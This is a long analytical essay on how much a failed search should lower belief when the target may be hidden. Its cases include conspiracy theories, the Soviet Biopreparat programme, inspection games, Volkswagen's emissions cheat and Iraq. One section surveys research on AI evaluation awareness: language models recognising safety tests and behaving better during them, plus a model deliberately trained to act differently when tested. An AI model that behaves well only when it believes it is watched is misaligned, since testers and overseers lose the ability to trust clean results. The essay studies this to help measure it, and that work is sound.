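The case is harder when the analyst never thought of hiding. Suppose she set P(H) at 0.3 and assumed that any programme would be in plain view, so a null finding lowers it to 0.04. A colleague then points out that the programme could be underground. Bayes' rule doesn't cover a possibility she had left out. A reasonable repair is to ask what c she would have chosen if she had thought of this before the search, and redo the calculation. If c is 0.2, her probability rises to 0.11. She can correct an oversight, but she has to guard against choosing c to get back her earlier answer.

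### Concealment as an auxiliary hypothesis

Philosophers of science call this the problem of auxiliary hypotheses. "The programme exists" predicts that inspectors will find something only when combined with an auxiliary hypothesis, such as "the programme is not hidden". If the inspectors find nothing, that counts against the pair, but logic alone can't determine which of the two to reject. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in general.

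In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) describes how Le Verrier twice explained an odd orbit by proposing an unseen planet, rightly the first time and wrongly the second. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory seemed to require. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and within a year astronomers had found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. He died believing in it, and several astronomers reported seeing it, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without one.

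Strevens worked out in 2001 how a Bayesian should divide the blame. Let A be the auxiliary, and suppose that the evidence rules out H and A together and does nothing else. Then:

P(H given N) = P(H) × [1 − P(A given H)] / [1 − P(A given H) × P(H)]

If A is "the programme is not hidden", P(A given H) is 1 − c, and the formula becomes:

P(H given N) = c × P(H) / [1 − (1 − c) × P(H)]

This is the formula behind the table above. With P(H) at 0.5 and c at 0.9, it gives 0.45/0.95, or 0.47. The probability of H always falls unless c is 1, but it falls little if P(H) is high and A was doubtful from the start. Gershman stresses that this sort of stubbornness needn't come from wishful thinking, because it follows from the arithmetic. He also treats "ad hoc" as a label for a hypothesis that has a low prior and makes the evidence very probable. On this view, no special rule against ad hoc claims of concealment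 is needed, because a low c already penalizes them, provided that the believer doesn't change c afterwards.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that his simplification is much stronger than it looks. In a weapons search, the formula holds only if a null finding is as probable with a hidden programme as with none, so inspectors must have no chance of finding what is hidden. Suppose instead that they would certainly find an unhidden programme and that each visit has an independent 0.3 chance of finding a hidden one. With P(H) at 0.5 and c at 0.9, the first null finding lowers P(H) to 0.39, where the formula gives 0.47. Ten null findings lower it to 0.02, while the formula still gives 0.47. Gershman notes the restriction and thinks cases that violate it are probably rare. In weapons inspections such cases are normal, because few hiding places are perfect.

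Gershman has an argument for ignoring such exceptions, but it seems to me to repeat the third analyst's mistake.

He assumes that people expect only a few auxiliary hypotheses to matter, and that each of those makes the evidence nearly certain. His derivation uses the evidence to work out which auxiliaries remain probable, then uses those auxiliaries to calculate how probable the evidence was. Suppose a government could hide a programme in ten equally likely ways, only one of which would defeat the inspectors. Before the first visit, a hidden programme has a 0.1 chance of escaping detection. If the inspectors find nothing, anyone who still believes in a hidden programme should think it is using the one method that works, and should be nearly certain that a second visit will find nothing too. The first null finding still has to be weighed using the original probability of 0.1.

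Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, apply Strevens's formula to conspiracy theories. They borrow his distinction between a "glorious" rescue, such as the positing of Neptune, and a "desperate" one, which saves a poorly supported hypothesis by giving up a better supported auxiliary. The third analyst's rescue is desperate. He gave the programme a probability of only 0.3 of existing, and a probability of 0.8 of being unhidden if it existed, but he kept the hypothesis that it existed by giving up the assumption that it would be unhidden.

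Poth and Dolega also argue that a belief which keeps failing must eventually fall, because each failure lowers its probability. Each failure does lower the probability, but it doesn't follow that the belief must eventually fall. The analyst with c at 0.9 lowers P(H) after every visit, but her reductions total less than 0.03. Repeated failures bring down a belief only if they keep counting against every version of it.

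People can discount null findings sensibly when they know about the adversary beforehand. Gershman describes an experiment in which players chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold. Some players knew that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks, and others knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace them with gold, but none of them knew when this had happened. Players learned less from finding rocks when they knew about the bandit, as they should under Bayes' rule. It is less clear whether people reason this way about beliefs they care about. The philosopher Mandelbaum argues that belief change works less like Bayesian updating than like a psychological immune system that protects the believer.

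### Keeley on conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are the best-known beliefs that survive by treating missing evidence as expected. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines one as an explanation of an event by the actions of a relatively small group working in secret. The conspirators need secrecy because they are not all-powerful, and other people would stop them if they acted openly. A conspiracy theory therefore assumes a high c.

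Keeley thinks such theories can still be true and reasonable, because Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair were real conspiracies. He objects to how much distrust the theories require as time passes, not to their being unfalsifiable. As positive evidence fails to appear, he argues, the believer has to doubt more and more of the institutions that produce reliable information. Nearly everyone depends on those institutions for nearly everything they know. Even scientists haven't done most of the experiments behind the theories they accept.

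This argument can be put in Bayesian terms. Suppose the prior probability that the conspiracy exists, P(H), is 0.5, and the police, a newspaper and a court investigate in turn. If the conspiracy exists, each investigation will find it unless the conspiracy controls the body investigating. Given that it exists, the probability is 0.5 that it controls none of the three, 0.3 that it controls only the police, 0.15 that it controls only the police and the newspaper, and 0.05 that it controls all three.

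| Investigations that found nothing | What the conspiracy must control | P(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.50 |
| 1 | The police | 0.33 |
| 2 | The police and the newspaper | 0.17 |
| 3 | All three | 0.05 |

The believer can always name a version of the theory that fits the evidence so far, but the version that still fits after three investigations started with only a twentieth of the theory's probability. Someone who responds to each investigation by saying the investigators must have been in on it is raising c after the search.

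Keeley also notes that conspiracy theorists count evidence against their theory as evidence for it. The more the authorities publish in support of the official account, the more the theorist says that they must badly want people to believe it. This reversal would work only if officials with nothing to hide would publish less than officials who were hiding something.

One of Keeley's examples is the theory that the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms was watching the men who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, bungled a plan to arrest them at the last moment, and covered this up. The bureau strongly denied having had any warning. It would deny this whether it was innocent or guilty, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The theorist is right not to change his mind because of the denial, but he would be wrong to count it as support for his theory.

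Dismissing a claim of concealment can be a mistake, as it would have been with Watergate. In Poth and Dolega's account, the Nixon administration's denials counted against a conspiracy only if the administration was reliable. Investigators who suspected a cover-up were right to doubt that. Their suspicion led to something they could check, and the Oval Office tapes confirmed the cover-up. Keeley accepts that no test can separate warranted conspiracy theories like this one from the rest in advance.

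### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a real case on a much larger scale. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Its institutes employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons.

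In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, and the United States publicly questioned the explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 the team reported that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

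Western intelligence missed the size of the programme and how much of it ran under civilian cover. Insiders ended the concealment. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991 and came away convinced that the programme existed, despite their hosts' obstruction and denials. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

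The people who suspected the programme before 1989 had better grounds than the absence of evidence, because a rare disease had broken out near a military laboratory and the official explanation had weaknesses. But nobody had searched the institutes, so the lack of any discovery inside them should not have changed anyone's opinion much in either direction.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) argues that a more ambitious conspiracy is less likely to stay secret, because it is hard to get people to work together on long, complex projects, let alone in secret. The rule is sensible, and it makes silence from insiders evidence against a hidden programme, but Biopreparat shows how slowly it can work. If a programme of this kind has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing somebody who knows enough to expose it, the chance that it gets through fifteen years without such a loss is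 0.46. An analyst who started with a probability of 0.5 that the programme existed, and had no other evidence, should have lowered it to 0.32 by then. Her reasoning would have been sound even though the programme was real.

Biopreparat shows that a closed state can hide a very large programme behind civilian work, which is a reason to set c high and the yearly chance of exposure low for similar states. It is much weaker evidence about P(H), so it does little to answer someone who doubts that another state has a hidden programme. To learn how often suspicions of hidden programmes are right, an analyst would also have to count the suspected programmes that turned out not to exist.

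### What can justify a value of c

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* includes prior probability and who benefits among its criteria for believing a conspiracy theory. For a weapons programme, motive is often the easiest part of c to judge. A government that has signed a treaty banning a weapon has a strong reason to hide any it keeps, but one that wants to deter its neighbours has a reason to let them know about the weapon, because it can't deter them if they don't suspect it exists.

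A government's ability to hide a weapons programme depends on the weapon. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so a government can hide a biological programme in a working factory. Producing material for a nuclear bomb takes specialised plant that is harder to pass off as something else. An analyst has to avoid counting this ability twice, because it also affects d(hidden), the chance that a search finds a hidden programme.

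Hiding a weapons programme also makes it harder to run. Scientists can't share results freely, managers have to split the work among sites and the army can't test openly. These difficulties can lower c, because a government may decide not to bother hiding. They can also lower P(H), because it may decide that a weapon it has to hide isn't worth having. The two priors therefore can't always be set separately. Suppose that under a weak treaty P(H) is 0.5 and c is 0.5. Under a stricter treaty, every remaining programme is hidden, so c is 1, but most governments give up their programmes, so P(H) is 0.2. After unlimited null findings from a search that can't detect hidden programmes, the probability of H is 0.33 under the weak treaty and 0.20 under the strict one, even though c is higher under the strict one.

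Past programmes give a base rate for concealment, but the record leaves out those that nobody discovered. Suppose there have been 100 programmes, 60 hidden and 40 open, and that historians know about all the open ones but only 30 per cent of the hidden ones. Their list has 18 hidden programmes and 40 open ones, so the hidden share, c, appears to be 0.31 when it is 0.6.

Anyone who knew that the discovery rate was 30 per cent could correct for this by dividing 18 by 0.3, but nobody knows the rate. If it were 60 per cent, the same list would imply 30 hidden programmes and a c of 0.43; if it were 10 per cent, 180 programmes and a c of 0.82. An analyst who expects hidden programmes to escape notice will choose a low rate, and so get a higher c than a colleague who uses the same list but assumes a higher rate.

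The most useful cases for estimating the rate are those that came to light for reasons unrelated to searchers' skill. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The collapse of the Soviet Union also brought cases to light. Historians can then compare what existed with what outsiders had detected at the time. Such cases are few, and governments that confess or collapse may not be typical, so they support a range for c better than a single figure. An analyst whose conclusion changes across that range should report the range of conclusions too.

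### How null findings narrow H

The hypothesis H, "the programme exists", covers everything from a factory filling bombs to a box of documents in a retired scientist's garden. A search is much more likely to find the factory than the box. Each search that finds nothing therefore makes H less probable, and also makes it more likely that the programme, if it exists, is closer to the box than the factory.

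Suppose each visit independently has a 0.9 chance of finding a large active programme, a 0.4 chance of finding a small one and a 0.05 chance of finding a dormant one (records and trained people). The last row of the table gives the expected harm, counting a large programme as 100 units, a small one as 20 and a dormant one as 2.

| | Before any visit | After one null finding | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
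| Large programme | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Small programme | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dormant programme | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| No programme | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| P(H) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Expected harm | 24.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

After three visits, P(H) has fallen to two fifths of its original value, but the expected harm has fallen to about a fourteenth. An official who looks only at P(H) will greatly underestimate what the inspections have achieved. He may also keep using the word "programme" without noticing that the programme he now believes in is smaller. Analysts can prevent this by defining H in advance as something specific, such as the ability to produce a stated quantity of a weapon within a year.

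The expected harm falls so quickly here because the most harmful version of the programme is also the easiest to find. If a small programme could do as much harm as a large one, the expected harm would start at 40.2 and still be 7.2 after three visits, a fall to 18 per cent of its starting value instead of 7 per cent. A dormant programme can also restart after the inspectors leave. Finding nothing rules out a large programme only if the inspectors could have seen one. Biopreparat was large and active for years before anyone outside found it, and no search during that time could have ruled it out.

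## Estimating the chance of detection when the hider adapts to the search

Inspectors who find nothing often have only a rough idea of d, the chance that they would have found something if it were there. If they guess a single value for d and use it for search after search, they can become far too confident that nothing is there. The hider may also change d once he learns how they search.

### When nobody knows how good the search is

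Suppose a team is looking for a buried chemical tank with a new sensor and has no idea how well the sensor works, so it treats every value of d from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The sensor gives no false alarms, so f is zero. The value of d is the same on every pass over the field, and for a given d the passes succeed or fail independently. (The figures in this and the later worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

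For a single pass, not knowing d makes no difference. The average of d is 0.5, so a null finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, as it would if the team knew that d was 0.5. For n passes, the chance of missing the tank every time is (1 − d)ⁿ, and the team has to average this over all the possible values of d:

likelihood ratio of n null findings = average of (1 − d)ⁿ = 1/(n + 1)

Ten null findings therefore have a ratio of 1/11. If the team had treated d as a known 0.5, it would have calculated a ratio of (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. Starting from even odds, the probability that the tank is there falls to 0.08 with the correct ratio and to 0.001 with the wrong one.

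The difference arises because ten misses in a row would be very unlikely if the sensor found half of all tanks, but likely if it barely works. If a tank is there despite the misses, the sensor is probably a bad one, so the team learns little from another pass. The first null finding has a ratio of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and the tenth 10/11. The product of all ten ratios is 1/11.

Values of d below 0.1 contribute 69 per cent of that 1/11 ratio, although the team gave them a probability of only 0.1. Ruling out very low values of d therefore helps the team far more than estimating the average precisely. The table compares a known d of 0.5 with two kinds of uncertainty that have the same average.

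| Null findings | d known to be 0.5 | d anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | d anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.091 |

The average of (1 − d)ⁿ is never smaller than the value the formula gives for the average d, so ignoring the uncertainty in d overstates what a run of null findings shows, or at best gets it right. The team could safely use 0.5 only if it brought a different sensor for each pass, with unrelated strengths and faults.

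This is a gradual version of the problem with searches that share a blind spot. The ratio can keep falling toward zero, because the team gave no probability to d being exactly zero, but it falls slowly. The team needs 99 null findings to bring it down to 1/100, whereas seven would be enough if the team knew that d was 0.5.

### Choosing where to look at random

Unlike a faulty sensor, a government hiding a banned weapon can respond to the inspectors' plans. Suppose it has ten sites where it could hide one, inspectors can visit two, and a visit always finds a weapon that is there. If the inspectors announce the two sites in advance, the government will use one of the other eight, so d is zero and the null finding has a ratio of 1. If they choose the two sites at random and keep the choice secret until they arrive, d is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.8. Five rounds that find nothing, each with a new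 random choice, have a combined ratio of about 0.33, which lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.25.

Mathematicians call situations like this inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines one as a model in which an inspector checks whether somebody is keeping to a legal obligation that he may have an interest in breaking, and in which any violation is strategic. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector's problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike the subject of an ordinary test, the inspected party can respond to how the sample is collected, so the inspector has to choose a method that still works when the other side knows what it is.

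By choosing sites at random with equal chances, the inspectors can guarantee a d of 0.2 however the government picks its site, as long as their draw stays secret. With two visits per round, the chances of a visit at the ten sites add up to 2, so at least one site must have a chance of 0.2 or less. A government that knows these chances will use the site with the lowest, so the inspectors do best by making them all equal. No plan can guarantee more than 0.2, because the government can escape 80 per cent of the time by picking its own site at random.

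Equal chances are no longer best if some sites are harder to search than others. Suppose that five of the sites are open workshops, where a visit finds a weapon with probability 0.9, and the other five are cluttered cellars, where the probability is 0.3. If the inspectors visit every site with a chance of 0.2, the government will use a cellar and d will be 0.06. They should instead visit each cellar with a chance of 0.3 and each workshop with a chance of 0.1, which makes d equal to 0.09 everywhere. Three quarters of their visits then go to the cellars, even though a visit there is less likely to find a weapon. Any other plan with the same number of visits would leave at least one site where d is below 0.09, and the government could hide the weapon there. If the inspectors were looking for a lost object that was equally likely to be at any site, they would do better to favour the workshops.

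If inspectors draw two of the ten sites afresh at random in each round, the ratio after five rounds is 0.33, whether or not the weapon moves. Visiting two new sites in each round until they have seen all ten is much better if nobody can move the weapon, because the ratio then falls to zero. But if the government can move the weapon between rounds, it only has to keep it hidden through the first round and then move it to a site that the inspectors have already visited. The ratio for the whole sweep is then 0.8, the same as for a single round.

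Any random plan depends on secrecy. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the government has a source in the inspectors' office who always passes on the plan in time. In a single round, this only lowers d from 0.2 to 0.15, but the loss is much larger over many rounds because the same source defeats all of them. After five rounds the ratio is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.33, or about 0.50, and further rounds can never bring it below 0.25.

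Inspections can also change whether there is anything to find. Avenhaus, Canty and their co-authors describe the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. Suppose a government gains 1 unit if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if inspectors catch it. On average, it gains by cheating only if d is below 1/6. A d of 0.2 therefore deters it, but the leak that lowers d to 0.15 gives it a reason to cheat again. If deterrence works, finding nothing is weak evidence that the government has no weapon, with a ratio of 0.8, but the design of the inspections had already given an analyst good reason to set P(H) low. That reasoning depends on how well she has estimated the government's gains and losses. If getting caught would lose it just 2 units, it would cheat whenever d was below 1/3.

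### Hiding some of the evidence from someone who suspects nothing

An inspector who doesn't know she has an opponent can go much further wrong than one who allows for a clever opponent and so at least uses a low d. *Deception through Half-Truths* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies how far an adversary can mislead an observer without lying, by masking some of what the observer would have seen.

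In Estornell and colleagues' model, an observer uses a set of yes-or-no facts to predict what will happen next. An adversary sees all the facts first and may hide some of them, up to a limit. The observer then updates by Bayes' rule but wrongly assumes that the missing facts are missing by chance. Estornell and colleagues prove that in some cases hiding facts can push the observer's beliefs as far from the truth as possible.

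Their proof uses facts that are individually rare. For example, suppose a factory's log has 1,000 daily entries, each with a 0.0069 chance of recording a toxic leak, and a single leak is enough to poison the river downstream. The log will record about seven leaks on average, and the chance that it records at least one is 0.999. Suppose it records seven and the owner deletes those entries. An inspector then reads 993 clean entries and finds seven gaps. She gives each gap the usual 0.0069 chance of having been a leak, so she concludes that the river is safe with a probability of 0.95. She was almost certain of a leak before she read the log, and now she is fairly confident that there was none, even though every entry she read was true.

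She overestimates d. She thinks a log with only seven gaps would nearly always show a leak if there had been one, but the owner has made sure it never would. If she knew he deleted every record of a leak he could, she would expect to see no leaks in the log whether or not there had been any. The clean entries would then have a ratio of 1, and she would stay almost certain that the river was in danger. The gaps would also be evidence against him, unless he deleted some innocent entries as well.

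The theorem shows what is possible in networks built for the purpose, not what usually happens. Estornell and colleagues also prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the most misleading set of facts to hide, on the standard assumption that P is not equal to NP. But they found efficient methods for some simpler kinds of network, and the factory owner can see which entries to delete without an algorithm, so this result gives the inspector little protection.

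Estornell and colleagues say that even careful reasoners often overlook an adversary altogether. They mention trading programs that learned from lists of buy and sell orders and were then misled by fake ones. The people who built those programs had treated the orders as facts about the market, without considering that somebody might place orders just to have them seen.

### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

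Some subjects can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so they don't need to hide anything in advance. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in the United States and passed the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds.

The people who exposed them weren't looking for a cheat. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, invited bids to test diesel cars sold in America. It wanted to show European legislators that diesels could have low emissions of nitrogen oxides, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University engine laboratory that did the work. The ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how the laboratory fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on various routes in California.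 It also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

The two Volkswagens met the federal standard for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

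A difference between road and laboratory results isn't suspicious in itself, since real driving includes hills, cold starts and hard acceleration. After later tests of other diesels, West Virginia University (2017) quoted one of its researchers as saying that a difference of 3 to 4 times, averaged over a trip, would not be surprising. By that standard, the second Volkswagen's lowest result was only slightly higher than a car without a defeat device might produce, but all of the first one's results were far higher.

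Let H be the hypothesis that a car pollutes far more in ordinary driving than the standard allows. If the car's software recognises the laboratory test, the chance of detection there, d, is zero. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds on H unchanged, however often the regulator repeats the test. Suppose that such a car has a 1 in 2 chance of emitting fifteen times what the standard allows on a given road trip, and that an honest car has a 1 in 50 chance. A trip with that result multiplies the odds on H by 25, and a trip without it multiplies them by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51.

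The road tests showed that the cars had high emissions, but not why. A faulty part could have had the same effect, and Volkswagen responded in December 2014 with a voluntary recall. According to CAFEE, the company admitted the cause to the California regulator on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the laboratory had submitted its report. Volkswagen's engineers then said that the cars had a "defeat device", software that recognised the test and reduced emissions only while it lasted.

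### AI models that recognise tests

AI developers face a similar problem when they test a language model before release by putting it in situations where it could misbehave, such as a programming task with an easy way to cheat. They call a model's ability to tell such a test from real use "evaluation awareness". Let H be the hypothesis that the model would misbehave in real use, and the null finding be a test in which it behaves well.

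Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but would misbehave in half of the rest. The chance of detection per test, d, is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If the model recognises each test independently of the others, twenty clean tests have a ratio of 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. If it always recognises this kind of test, the ratio is 1. A tester may know only that the model recognises 80 per cent of the kinds of test in use, and not whether it recognises hers. If all twenty of her tests are of one kind, the ratio is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5²⁰, which is almost exactly 0.80.

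Researchers have measured how often models recognise tests in several ways, which are not interchangeable. One is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) cite a rise in this rate from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in its system card (the safety report released with the model). They treat such figures as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

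Another method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. On an earlier benchmark by Needham and others in 2025, which Li and colleagues set out to improve, the top scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models using tools to carry out tasks.

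These scores aren't values of d, or even recognition rates in the example's sense. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound on awareness, provided that the model answers honestly, which they did not check. They also found that the choice of questions could change a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

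A third method is to examine the model's internal representations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguished internally between tests and real use, though this doesn't by itself show that they act on the distinction.

The largest of the six had 49 billion parameters, so the distinction isn't limited to the biggest commercial systems. Anthropic has used similar methods on its own models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the result as 43 per cent, compared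 with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how the model's behaviour changed in those transcripts, and this matters because a recognition rate alone doesn't determine d. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose H is true. Then:

d = r × (chance of misbehaving in a recognised test) + (1 − r) × (chance of misbehaving in an unrecognised test)

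If the two chances are equal, recognition has no effect on d. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, d falls in proportion to r. A model could also behave worse when it recognises a test.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

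A model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose greatly raised the success rate when the stated purpose was right and greatly lowered it when it was wrong. This kind of misunderstanding raises f, because a model that would respect warnings in real use may fail the test. A failed test is then weaker evidence of a dangerous model than it looks. The tests matched real cases only approximately, which limits the comparison.

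Another result from the same month points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line cut the rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent. It made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). For a tester checking whether a model had Fable 5.2's habit, twenty independent clean runs would have a ratio of about 0.0002 without the line and 0.23 with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment, but it measures the quantity that the formula uses.

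An average recognition rate can also mislead if the model recognises the most important tests more often than the others. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the clearest signs of recognition in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that hinted at a test. Suppose that a model recognises 43 of 100 tests and behaves well in those, and that only ten of the 100 could expose a particular fault. Suppose also that a model with the fault has a 50% chance of misbehaving in each of those ten tests that it doesn't recognise. If it recognises the ten at the average rate, ten clean results have a likelihood ratio of 0.035. If the ten are so contrived that it recognises nine of them, the ratio is 0.5.

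Developers have tried to make it harder for models to recognize a test, or to remove the effects of that recognition. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next reply. This is close to real use, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model can still notice the simulation if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

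Anthropic has also suppressed models' internal signals of recognising a test and repeated its tests. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on the rest, according to the findings thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that it may use the same signals to spot people trying to misuse it, so that suppressing them causes a problem that would not occur in real use.

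If nobody knows how a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, a tester may reasonably decide not to report clean results as reassurance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for this reason. The tests were still worth running, because the evaluator would have learned a great deal if the model had misbehaved despite recognising them.

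### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure d is to hide some things, send in the searchers and count how many they find. If a customs service plants 20 packages and its officers find 15, the natural estimate of d is 0.75, with some uncertainty because the sample is small. Someone who began by treating every value of d as equally likely should now put the probability that the officers find the next package at 16/22, or about 0.73.

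Such a trial can greatly increase the weight of later null findings. Ten null findings had a ratio of 1/11 for the team that knew nothing about its sensor. If the team first buries 20 tanks of its own and finds 15, the ratio falls to about 1/15,000, because the trial almost rules out the very low values of d that had kept it high. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because searchers with a d of only 0.86 have a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20.

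A good trial also includes places where nobody has planted anything, so that it measures f. Without them, officers could get a perfect score by reporting a find every time. Suppose the officers search 20 clean lorries and wrongly report a find in two. Then f is about 0.1, and the ratio of a null finding is 0.25/0.9, or 0.28.

Researchers can also plant faults in AI models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2025 work by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They showed that adjusting the model's internal signals made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Because they had planted the difference, they knew what a successful method should reveal.

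A detection rate from planted cases applies to real ones only if the two are equally easy to find, and planted cases may be easier. People can plant only what they know how to make, and searchers are likely to have thought of the same things. Searchers in a trial often know that there is something to find, so they keep going when they would otherwise have stopped. The planting can also leave traces, such as a fresh weld on a lorry used to test a search for smuggled goods. A real hider may have spent years learning how the searchers work and abandoning methods that failed.

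Planted cases can be harder to find than real ones. A real weapons programme needs staff, money and supplies, all of which leave traces that a single planted container lacks. An investigator who finds 40 per cent of planted containers might therefore do better against a real programme, but nobody can tell from the trial alone whether that figure is too high or too low for a real programme.

The calculation can include this doubt. Suppose the customs service thinks there is an even chance that a real smuggler's packages would resemble the planted ones. If they do, d is 0.75; if they don't, d is only 0.1. With no false alarms, the likelihood ratio for a null finding is then 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.58, instead of 0.25. After five searches that find nothing, the ratio is about 0.30, nearly all of it from the possibility that the packages are unlike anything in the trial. Planting more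 packages of the same kind would make the 0.75 estimate more precise but would not improve the 0.1 estimate.

Changing who plants the cases would help more. A separate team that knows the search methods, has time to prepare and gains something by beating the searchers will produce cases closer to those of a real adversary. The searchers shouldn't know how many cases there are, or whether there are any. Even then, the result holds only for a limited time, because a hider who learns which planted cases the searchers missed can copy them.

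## Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 1991 to 2004

Between 1991 and 2004 UN inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies and finally an occupying army searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For most of that time Iraq had no militarily significant stocks. But its government had hidden real weapons programmes before and still behaved as though it had something to hide, so searchers who found nothing had good reason to doubt that they would have found weapons if Iraq had them.

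Let H be the hypothesis that in early 2003 Iraq had usable stocks of chemical or biological weapons, or was working to produce banned weapons of any kind. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative.

### The nuclear programme that inspectors missed

In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and found nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in buildings that the agency did not inspect. The detection probability d for that work was close to zero, so the clean reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

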